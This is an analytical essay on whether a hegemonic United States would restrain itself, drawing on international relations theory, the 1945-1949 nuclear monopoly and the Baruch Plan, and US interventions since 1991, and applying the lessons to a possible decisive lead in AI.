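The record since 1990 mostly supports Wohlforth on balancing. In *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (1997), Layne thought the United States could sustain its strategy of dominance for "perhaps another decade". He and Waltz had predicted in 1993 that new great powers would soon emerge. By 2006 Layne admitted they had been wrong and gave three reasons. Other countries felt pressure to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Internal problems held back Russia, China, Germany and Japan. And an existing hegemon is harder to balance against than a rising one. Containing a hegemon is also a public good, so each weaker country would rather let the others do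 it.

Layne still thought the underlying logic was sound, and that China's rise might be starting to confirm it. But *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023) found the United States still safely ahead of China and the world still largely free of balancing. Waltz had also expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons, which it has not done.

In his reply to Monteiro, Wohlforth (2012) conceded that his own theory had said too little about minor powers, and that peace among the major ones depended partly on America's choice to stay involved. But he called the period since 1990 the most peaceful on record by almost any measure, including a person's chance of dying in organized violence. In his view, Monteiro's war figures amounted to Iraq and Afghanistan, where most of the fighting was against insurgents and had little to do with the theory. He doubted that patrons had made weak states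 safer, since superpower backing had often made regional wars deadlier.

Monteiro's theory does need to be compared with what patrons actually did. But a peaceful period under one great power does not show that having only one caused the peace. Nuclear weapons existed throughout, and Wohlforth acknowledged that researchers disagree about the causes. His review also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even if Wohlforth is right about the total amount of war, the remaining danger could fall heavily on the few states Washington dislikes.

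### Can soft balancing be proved wrong?

Robert Pape and Stephen Walt thought the skeptics were looking for the wrong kind of balancing. Countries that do not fear invasion have little reason to form a military alliance against the United States, but they may still want to restrain it. Layne describes this "soft balancing" as using diplomacy, international institutions and international law to constrain a hegemon and make its actions look illegitimate. In *World Politics*, Walt predicted that weaker states would balance this way, and would turn to military balancing only if the United States made a major effort to expand.

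Pape and Walt see French, Russian and Chinese resistance to UN authorization for the invasion of Iraq as soft balancing, a way of pushing back against American power. But the French government might have objected only because it thought the war was a mistake. In that case it would have objected to the same plan from a much weaker country, and calling its objection soft balancing would add nothing to the explanation. If every disagreement with Washington counts as soft balancing, no evidence could refute the theory.

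A stricter version of Waltz's claim could be tested. It would predict that opposition grows with the American lead even when American policy stays the same, and that some governments oppose policies they would otherwise support. If opposition faded whenever a more agreeable president took office, that would be evidence against it. European hostility did ease after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush in 2009, although American military power had hardly changed. A defender could plausibly reply that states respond to threatening behavior as well as to power. But this gives up Waltz's central point, because it implies that a well-behaved hegemon would have little to fear from other states and would be less of a danger to them.

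Waltz's own theory has the same weakness. He said a new balance would form but not when, which makes his prediction very hard to prove wrong. He also denied that the theory would be refuted if most states joined the stronger side. Layne did better by giving a rough date and admitting his mistake.

Soft balancing also did not stop the invasion. Monteiro observed that once Washington was determined to go ahead, no major power did much about it. Diplomatic opposition might still make acting alone harder. Martha Finnemore argued in *World Politics* that to use its power effectively, a dominant state needs legitimacy, which only others can grant. This gives them some influence for as long as the hegemon needs their cooperation.

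### The kindly master

These arguments all concern what a dominant state might eventually do, but the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that being at its mercy is already a harm. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices at will. His standard example is a slave whose kind master may never give a cruel order. The slave still depends on the master's good mood and has reason to flatter him. Kant had a similar thought about states, and Waltz quotes him as saying that injury may lie "merely in the condition of a more powerful neighbor prior to any action".

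On Pettit's view, a country whose hospitals and tax offices run on American models that Washington could switch off is unfree, even if the models never stop working. Its diplomats would probably also hesitate to vote against the United States, so the harm could extend to how the country behaves, even without any threat from Washington.

If Pettit is right, even a generous hegemony has a drawback for other states unless it is also self-limiting, and they can take that drawback into account when they judge whether they are better off.

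An obvious objection is that this condemns every great inequality of power, so Canada would be unfree merely because it borders the United States, however well the two get along. Pettit answers that domination comes from uncontrolled power, not from strength itself. A police force is far stronger than any citizen, but it does not dominate people if courts and voters really control it. A well-run country can provide that control, but there is usually no court with comparable power over states, so almost every unequal relationship between them involves domination to some degree.

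It seems more useful to treat domination as a harm that varies in degree and that benefits may outweigh. The harm is greater when the stronger state can do more damage, more quickly and with less loss to itself. After the Cold War, many Europeans apparently judged that the benefits were greater, and preferred a distant dominant power to a neighboring one. A senior diplomat quoted by Waltz said, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

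### What a decisive AI lead would change

Wohlforth's argument would become stronger once the United States had such a lead, because rivals would have even less chance of challenging it successfully. Gaining the lead could be more dangerous than holding it. Layne argues that a rising hegemon is easier to oppose than an established one, so rivals would have a reason to act early. Waltz regarded the First World War as a preventive war on all sides, driven more by fear of how the balance might shift than by present dangers. China might reason similarly if it believed it had two years before it fell permanently behind.

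In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs* about Brooks and Wohlforth's article, critics argued that a country needs "good enough" technology, not the best, and that an American technological lead might not decide a war with China. On that view, a lead of several months in AI models might change little, and the US would have to turn even a longer lead into weapons and production.

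The danger of overreach would probably grow. Wohlforth hoped that Iraq would make Americans more cautious, as Korea and Vietnam had turned them toward proxy wars and covert operations. That kind of learning depends on failure being painful. If machines did most of the fighting and administration, fewer Americans would die in an unwise intervention, and it could last longer.

Monteiro's weak states would be more exposed, but there might be fewer wars. In the example above, suppose AI surveillance made secret weapons programs so easy to detect that the yearly risk of attack while arming rose from 10 to 30 percent. The three-year risk would be about 66 percent, well above the 45 percent risk of staying unarmed, so the government would submit. The resulting peace would not be evidence that the hegemon was benign. If the hegemon's lead were large enough, the theory would no longer apply. Monteiro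 restricted it to a world where other states have real freedom of action, and noted that the ability to destroy every rival's nuclear forces in a first strike might end that world.

How well nuclear weapons would still protect a rival depends on how reliably AI could help find and destroy them. Waltz thought deterrence was easier than most Americans believed. Around 1999, China had only five to seven missiles that could reach almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the West Coast. Waltz doubted that Washington would risk losing Seattle or San Francisco by assuming it had found them all. If an attacker destroys each missile independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* missiles survives is 1 − *pᴺ*.

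| Chance of destroying each missile | 20 missiles | 200 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 64 percent chance that at least one survives | More than 99.9 percent |
| 99 percent | 18 percent | 87 percent |

A rival could therefore offset much better American targeting by building more missiles, without matching American AI. *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* (Monteiro, 2012) makes the related point that nuclear weapons let states counter threats without a massive conventional buildup. The calculation assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. If an attacker could exploit a flaw in the command system to disable every missile at once, the number of missiles would be irrelevant, though the attacker would have to be very sure that the exploit worked.

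Even if deterrence survived, it would prevent only some abuses. A Chinese threat of nuclear retaliation is believable if the United States invades China or tries to destroy its government. It is much less believable if the United States bans chip sales, steals data or manipulates public opinion, because nobody expects a country to start a nuclear war over those. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some of them, including Japan and Germany, rely on the American arsenal, which cannot protect them from the United States.

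## American conduct during the nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had a decisive weapon that no other country possessed, the atomic bomb, from its first test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. During that time it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor threatened war to stop the Soviet bomb program, and it formally offered to hand atomic weapons over to an international body. This is probably the best historical evidence that a dominant America would restrain itself. But this conduct shows restraint only if the United States could have acted otherwise, and for most of the period it had very few usable bombs.

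### The arsenal

The series of US nuclear weapon totals in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* differs from the one in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
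| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official counts and Gartner's may describe the same arsenal at different dates. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, puts the total at 13 at the end of June 1947, which matches the official figure. If the official counts are from midyear and Gartner's are from December, they form one rising series from 1946 on: 9, 11, 13, 32, 50, 110, 170, 235. On that reading, the United States had about 50 bombs when the Berlin crisis began in June 1948 and about 200 when the Soviet Union tested its own.

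Paul Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* describes why an American atomic attack would have been slow and probably inaccurate. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry atomic bombs. All belonged to one group based at Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A team of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one bomb. All the teams together could prepare two a day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a simulated attack, and no bomber crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized explosion to be effective.

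In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, according to Alex Wellerstein's blog Nuclear Secrecy. This was many more than the United States had. President Truman did not learn how few there were until 1947, when someone present recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Planners then thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. Even that may not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not win the war, according to the historian David Holloway.

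The Soviet army could have taken much of Europe. Avey gives it an estimated 175 divisions, including 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union, against about ten Western divisions in 1949. In November 1948, Truman approved a policy paper stating that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. Some of these estimates were too high, but Avey doubts that the errors were large enough to matter.

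Almost nobody outside the government could check any of this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his speech.

### The Baruch Plan

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who supervised the bomb project from Washington, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They thought only an international agreement could provide security after that, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, reflected their reasoning and proposed putting all dangerous atomic work under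 an international agency. The plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. The text of his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), sets out a sequence:

1. Governments would agree on a charter for an International Atomic Development Authority, including the stages by which it would take control.
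2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. It would run every plant able to make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under license.
3. Governments would fix penalties for violations, such as keeping a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No great power could use its United Nations veto to protect a violator.
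4. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over what it knew about producing atomic energy.

The plan simplified inspection by giving the Authority the sole legal right to run dangerous plants. Any such plant outside its control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what a government intended to do with it. Baruch defended the change to the veto by arguing that there would be little time for debate, since he estimated that a country that seized one of the plants could have a bomb within a year.

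Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that reversed this order and kept the veto. Governments would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and would discuss enforcement only after the ban took effect, according to the US Energy Department history *International Control*. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), a Russian account sympathetic to Moscow, reports that the plan gave them three months to destroy existing bombs.

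Each government proposed a sequence of steps that left the other to bear the risk if the process broke down halfway. If Baruch's sequence had collapsed early, the United States would still have had its bombs and its knowledge, while the Soviet Union might already have let foreigners survey its uranium. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. But American scientists would still have known how to make more, so even the Soviet proposal would not have made the two countries equal.

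The United States continued its own program during the talks. On July 1, twelve days after Gromyko spoke, American forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They had moved the atoll's 167 inhabitants elsewhere. They exploded a second bomb under water on July 25. The United States had planned the tests months earlier and invited foreign observers, including Soviets, but the timing made it easy for Moscow to call the American proposal a fraud.

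The Soviet position softened a little in late 1946. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes files from Stalin's archive showing that a Soviet scientific adviser thought his side appeared to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though within the Security Council system. At the end of December, ten of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

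Historians disagree about whether the United States offered the Baruch Plan in good faith. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, who wrote the official history of the American atomic program, treat it as a serious offer. Barton Bernstein argued in a 1974 article that neither government would take the risks the other required. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko went further in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), suggesting that Washington offered terms it expected Stalin to refuse. Stalin probably would have refused any terms. He had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

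Stalin's insincerity does not prove that Truman was sincere, though. The United States could have frozen bomb production during the talks. It would have sacrificed very little, since it built only seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, according to the Energy Department, and it could have ended the freeze at any time. Baruch's offer was remarkable by the standards of great powers, and many of the people who drafted it clearly believed in it, but it would have stopped production only after the whole system was running, so the United States gave up nothing.

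### Britain loses its share

The Soviet Union was at least a rival. Britain had helped to build the bomb, and the United States cut it off too.

In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their atomic work and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. A year later they agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress knew nothing about them when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The act put the American program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and prohibited it from sharing information about bombs with any other country, including Britain. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had protested to Truman in June and received no reply.

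In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, which Britain tested in 1952. Later in 1947 American legislators learned that the United States still needed British consent to use its atomic bombs, and several were appalled. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent in return for a limited exchange of information. It depended heavily on American economic aid and was in a poor position to insist on keeping the right.

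On paper, the right of consent was the kind of outside limit that would make a hegemon self-limiting. It lasted less than five years, and Americans with the power to remove it did so as soon as they learned of it. The act did limit the president, but it did so by stopping Truman from keeping Roosevelt's promises, which left an ally worse off. Congress answers to American voters, and the limits it places on a president can reduce his generosity to other countries as well as the danger he poses to them.

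### Who could use the bomb

The act also helped keep the weapons out of military hands. The commission took charge of them in January 1947, and Truman refused when defense officials asked for custody during the Berlin crisis.

The Berlin crisis began on June 24, 1948, when the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the Western-occupied part of the city. The United States and Britain supplied it by air, and in July Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. Newspapers assumed that these were atomic bombers, but none had been modified to carry atomic bombs, and the United States had sent no such bombs with them. The government did not correct the newspapers, and so used its nuclear monopoly as an implied threat.

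In September Truman approved NSC-30, the first formal policy on using atomic weapons. It required the armed forces to be ready to use "all appropriate means available, including atomic weapons", and left the decision to use them to the president. Truman told his defense secretary that he prayed he would never have to make that decision, but would if necessary. So he was willing to use the bomb again in a war, and he held back because he objected to starting one.

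The threat may have worked to some extent. Avey argues that the Soviet leaders were cautious throughout the monopoly because they privately feared an atomic attack. They withdrew from Iran in 1946, dropped their demands on Turkey, and accepted defeat in Berlin when the airlift succeeded. Avey concedes there is little direct evidence that the bomb affected their decisions over Berlin. The monopoly did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, the Berlin blockade, or the Soviet bomb.

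### The case for an ultimatum

Some people thought the United States was wasting its chance to prevent the rise of a nuclear rival. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The military historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American planners, though their leaders often spoke of it cryptically because striking first went against a strong national ideal. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, lists Churchill among those who used the same reasoning.

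The best-known advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons. He wanted a world government with control of atomic energy, and thought the Soviet Union might accept one if the alternative was war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, goes through his statements and separates three positions:

- The West should attack the Soviet Union.
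- The West should attack unless Moscow accepts international control, and Moscow will probably accept.
- The West should attack unless Moscow accepts, and Moscow will probably refuse.

Perkins finds that Russell never held the first position and publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947. In September 1945 he wrote privately that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to establish a world empire. In a 1947 speech he said it was "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. By March 1948, after the takeover in Czechoslovakia, he offered no opinion on whether it would. In a private letter that May, he no longer expected the Russians to yield without war but still favored the threat.

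Perkins is right that critics such as the journalist I. F. Stone caricatured Russell as simply wanting to bomb Russia. But the difference between threatening war and wanting it is a weaker defense of Russell than Perkins suggests. Russell himself said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." If the chance of refusal is 10 percent, an ultimatum that its author means to carry out creates a 10 percent chance of atomic war. Russell could estimate the chance of refusal only very roughly, and his estimate changed completely in about six months while his recommendation stayed much the same.

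Someone who expects an AI lead to be temporary could make the same argument out of concern for humanity. Russell wanted peace, but his plan required the West to impose itself on the whole world until the world learned better.

### Why Truman did not do it

The political scientist George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States did not start a preventive war while it alone had nuclear weapons. Quester thought this inaction needed explaining, because a war in which only one side had a few crude bombs might have prevented a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* credits him with examining every hypothesis.

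The explanation that best fits the military facts is that war would have done the United States too much harm and achieved too little. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a state can build nuclear weapons despite a hostile great power if its other strengths would make a preventive war very damaging to the attacker. To use invented numbers, suppose a Soviet bomb would do the United States 100 units of harm, and a war would do it 60 units of harm with a 50 percent chance of preventing the bomb. The war would avert an expected 50 units of harm, less than the 60 it would cause, so attacking would not be worthwhile. In reality, the Soviet army in Europe would have made a war very damaging, and the American air force could not hit its practice targets, which made success doubtful.

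The shortage of bombs was partly a choice, so it is not a fully independent explanation for American restraint. Technical trouble at the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium, slowed production, but Groves also struggled to hold the wartime organization together. A government planning to exploit its monopoly would presumably have made bombs its first priority in 1945. Truman did not find out how many he had until 1947. His neglect is some evidence, and better evidence than his speeches, that he had no plans to coerce anyone.

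Some American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. Bush and Conant's estimate was about right, but Groves had talked of up to twenty years, and in July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Officials who believed they had four more years had no reason to decide that summer whether to use the monopoly before it ended. They might have shown less restraint if they had known the actual date.

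The moral explanation for American restraint is hard to separate from the others, since every motive pointed the same way. One test is the period just after the monopoly, when the shortage of bombs had ended. The official stockpile reached 841 warheads in 1952 and 1,703 in 1954, far more than the Soviet Union had. If only weakness had held the United States back, the temptation to attack should have grown, and it did. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) showed that preventive-war thinking was much more common in official circles then than historians had realized. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment.

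Even so, neither president attacked. NSC-68, the strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war because atomic attacks alone would probably not make Moscow surrender and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Later that year, the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he talked to a reporter about destroying Soviet atomic sites, and Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast. By then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with atomic bombs, at least against Europe, so this period is not a clear test of American self-restraint either.

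Public opinion probably helped keep the government from starting a war. The planners Gentile describes would not have needed to be cryptic if the public had not cared, and voters' impatience to bring soldiers home after 1945 left the country without the army it would have needed to occupy Russia. But people could understand the question of whether to start a war without secret information. Public opinion had much less influence over matters that few people knew about, such as the size of the arsenal or the promises to Britain.

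American scruples seem to have been real, but there were always other reasons for restraint. The fact that the United States issued no ultimatum is a little stronger evidence of scruples than the fact that it started no war, because a threat would have taken fewer forces and the public did not know how weak the arsenal was. The Soviet leaders may have known more, since Avey thinks that spies had almost certainly given them the outlines of American war plans.

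### How far the case applies to AI

The main reasons for caution in the 1940s might not apply to a country with a very large AI lead. In the example above, if better weapons and intelligence reduced the cost of war from 60 to 10 and raised the chance of success to 90 percent, attacking would bring an expected gain of 80 instead of a loss of 10. A government that considered only this calculation would then attack. Truman's record cannot show whether scruples alone would prevent an attack in that situation.

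The problem that defeated the Baruch Plan would probably return with AI, because any agreement that asks the leader to give up its advantage and others to accept inspection has to settle who goes first. Verification would also be harder, since a country can destroy a bomb in front of witnesses but cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that diplomats discussed nuclear control after everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while future technologies may not give such a vivid warning first.

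Secrecy did not preserve the nuclear monopoly for long. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even if AI projects had security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Private companies are also developing AI and selling access to millions of customers, whereas only the government had atomic bombs.

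The shortness of the monopoly most weakens the claim that American restraint would last. Truman was president from the first test in New Mexico to the first Soviet test, so the period cannot show what a less scrupulous successor would have done with the same advantage. The monopoly also ended just as the arsenal was becoming large enough to use. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible would be even shorter, but it might be usable much sooner. Truman's crews needed two days to assemble one bomb, while a company with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a finished model in an afternoon.

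## American use of force and influence since 1991

The nuclear monopoly lasted four years under one president. American military dominance since the Soviet collapse in 1991 has lasted much longer, under six presidents from both parties, so it is better evidence of how the country behaves when no other state can match it. In that time the United States fought several wars it could have avoided. It also led alliances that many countries were eager to join.

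### Counting interventions

The fullest list of American military actions comes from the Military Intervention Project at Tufts University, run by the political scientists Monica Toft and Sidita Kushi. It covers any threat, display or direct use of force by the United States against another state or foreign actor. *Dying by the Sword* (Toft and Kushi 2023) counts 392 interventions between 1776 and 2019, 29 percent of them after the Cold War. Powell's review of the book reports an average of 2.4 new interventions a year from 1946 to 1989 and 3.7 a year from 1990 to 2019. The rate therefore rose by about half as the country's main enemy, the Soviet Union, disappeared. Toft and Kushi also find, in *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force*, that the share of disputes started by America's adversaries fell sharply. This makes it hard to explain the increase as a response to attacks.

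But an intervention can be very small. The case files of the Military Intervention Project (2023) have one entry for the whole Afghan war and one for a mission that sent three advisers and a cargo plane to Sierra Leone. They list a four-day landing exercise with Croatia in 2000 as an intervention against Yugoslavia with the objective "Maintain Empire", although American and Croatian officials denied that it was a show of force. In 2001 China threatened war if Taiwan declared independence, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the region for a one-day exercise. The files count this as an American intervention too, although many people in Taiwan presumably welcomed it.

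Toft and Kushi applied stricter standards to evidence than to definitions. The standard dataset of armed disputes between states lists 268 in which the United States showed some hostility, but they could confirm only 186. They also exclude drone campaigns and the wars against Native American nations from their total. Kushi thinks government secrecy makes the recent figures too low, according to Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022). The Charles Koch Foundation, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, funded the project, but anyone can check the case files.

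A narrower definition would remove many of the small cases. Kisangani and Pickering, in *International Military Intervention, 1989-2005*, count only regular forces that cross a border, which would exclude a carrier in international waters. Severity matters more than the total, and Toft says that the United States has recently used force more often than it has merely displayed it, whereas displays were more common over American history as a whole.

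It is hard to establish whether US dominance caused the increase. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) found a significant rise after 1990, using a time-series model that allows for the effect of earlier interventions and several other influences. It adds that the world as a whole did not necessarily become more violent. But the Cold War ended only once, and at about the same time Yugoslavia collapsed and the UN Security Council began to authorize more missions, so no statistical model can fully separate the effects of these changes.

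### Years at war and numbers of dead

Monteiro, whose theory predicts wars between a dominant state and weak ones, calculated in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those two decades, less than 10 percent of American history, accounted for more than 25 percent of the country's time at war.

Monteiro lists four wars: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003. By calendar year, Afghanistan accounts for 11 of the 13 years at war. The invasion of Iraq adds none, because the United States was already fighting in Afghanistan. A count of war years therefore measures how long the United States fought, but is nearly useless for judging how much damage it did or how many wars it chose.

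*OVERVIEW* (2026), from Brown University's Costs of War project, estimates that the wars that followed the September 11 attacks had directly killed 905,000 to 940,000 people as of 2023, including at least 408,749 civilians. It estimates another 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths from causes such as disease and malnutrition. The budgetary cost was about $8 trillion, including homeland security and care for veterans through 2050, according to YubaNet.

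The project estimated indirect deaths rather than counting them. It multiplied direct deaths by four (Common Dreams, 2023), an average that the Geneva Declaration Secretariat (2008) had proposed for contemporary conflicts. With 905,000 to 940,000 direct deaths, this gives 3.62 million to 3.76 million indirect deaths. But the Secretariat had found ratios from 3 to 15 in conflicts with good data, depending on how poor the country was beforehand, how long the fighting lasted and how much aid arrived. Those ratios would give 2.7 million to 14 million indirect deaths. The Small Arms Survey notes that researchers have no agreed way to check which method is right.

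The total of 4.5 million deaths includes victims of the Taliban, the Islamic State and the warring sides in Yemen, and Costs of War's *How Death Outlives War* explicitly declines to assign responsibility to any one combatant. It would therefore be wrong to quote the total as the death toll of American policy. The deaths that others caused are still relevant, since some of those conflicts began or grew because of an American invasion.

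### Kosovo, Iraq and Libya

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council had not authorized the bombing, and Russia and China would have vetoed any resolution that did. Serbian forces expelled far more people after the bombing began, about 850,000 in all. But they withdrew after 78 days, and most of the refugees went home. The United States annexed nothing, and the UN took over the administration of Kosovo. An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone later called the war "illegal but legitimate".

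*Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) lists Kosovo among humanitarian interventions that have typically failed to achieve their aims. That seems too harsh, since the intervention achieved its main aim of getting Serbian forces out and refugees back. But the war did not end the violence. Albanians took revenge on Serbs, many of whom fled, and Kosovar rebels were attacking outposts inside Serbia by early 2000. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians, by Human Rights Watch's estimate. When an American plane hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, Washington apologized and paid compensation much faster than it usually does for weaker countries.

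Iraq is the strongest evidence against American benevolence. The Bush administration justified its March 2003 invasion mainly by claiming that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. It argued that earlier Security Council resolutions already permitted force, a reading that most other governments and international lawyers rejected. UN inspectors were working in Iraq at the time and had not found the weapons. The invasion removed a murderous dictator, but the insurgency and sectarian war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people and helped produce the Islamic State.

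A US-led search team reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and both the Senate and a presidential commission examined why the intelligence had been wrong. The consequences for Americans were limited. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers of abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, but nobody prosecuted the officials who had planned the war. Voters reelected President Bush in 2004, then turned against his party two years later. Iraq received large sums for reconstruction but no reparations. In 2011 Iraqi leaders refused to give American troops immunity from local courts, and the last troops left that December. Iraq's refusal came close to being an effective outside limit on American power, although President Obama also wanted to leave.

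The legal basis was much stronger in Libya. In March 2011, as Muammar Qaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, with five members abstaining and none opposed. NATO halted the advance within days. It then kept bombing for seven months, until the rebels overthrew and killed Qaddafi. Russia and China said they had never agreed to that campaign. Rival militias were soon fighting over the country.

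A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians in Libya was overstated, and that a limited mission had drifted into regime change. Obama called the failure to plan for the aftermath his worst mistake, but neither the report nor his admission did much for Libyans. The Libyan and Iraqi cases suggest that American and allied institutions are fairly good at discovering errors but bad at repairing them, and that most of the harm happens before the discovery. If a state with a large AI lead could act faster, a correction that takes five years would help the people affected even less.

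### Venezuela, Iran, Greenland and Cuba

In 2026 the US government acted more openly for its own advantage. On January 3 American forces attacked Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. President Trump said the United States would run the country for a time and spoke freely about its oil. Officials described the raid as law enforcement with military support, but an indictment in New York did not give the United States the right to invade Venezuela. Many Venezuelans were pleased that Maduro was gone, because he had held on to power after an election that he almost certainly lost.

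The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and told the UN that it was acting in collective self-defense with Israel. At the end of February 2026, the two countries went to war with Iran on a much larger scale.

Washington put pressure on Cuba without invading it. Cuba had depended on Venezuelan oil, but the supply stopped after Maduro's capture, and in late January Trump threatened tariffs on any country that replaced it. By mid-February the *New York Times* was describing an American blockade that had brought Cuba close to collapse. Fuel shortages harm hospitals and bus passengers before they affect government ministers.

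Greenland belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally that had sent troops to fight beside Americans in Afghanistan. Trump insisted that the United States should own the island, and for a while he would not rule out taking it by force. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries until they agreed to a sale, then withdrew the threat within days and said he would not use force. It isn't clear whether he changed his mind or someone stopped him. European governments were preparing to retaliate, financial markets had fallen, and members of his party objected. If those pressures decided the matter, outside limits still worked, but only because Europe could do real economic damage in return, which Cuba could not.

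### Would an outsider prefer American dominance?

In a February 2026 piece for his newsletter, Nonzero, Robert Wright used this record to question the AI race. People who want the United States to win usually say that it would use hegemony more responsibly than China would. Wright proposes judging the two countries by how well they have followed the central rule of the UN Charter, which forbids attacking other states except in self-defense or with the Security Council's permission.

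He counts the American invasions of Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003, the bombing of Serbia in 1999, and the 2020 air strike in Iraq that killed Iran's top military commander. Adding Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in 2026 makes seven breaches, and the war that began after he wrote would make eight. He leaves out arguable cases such as Libya and Syria. He writes that China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. An observer with no loyalty to either country would therefore not find it obvious that China was the more dangerous candidate for hegemony.

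Wright does not claim that Chinese dominance would be better. He accepts for the sake of argument that China's autocracy is a distinctive reason for concern, and he wants the US and Chinese governments to negotiate some form of international control.

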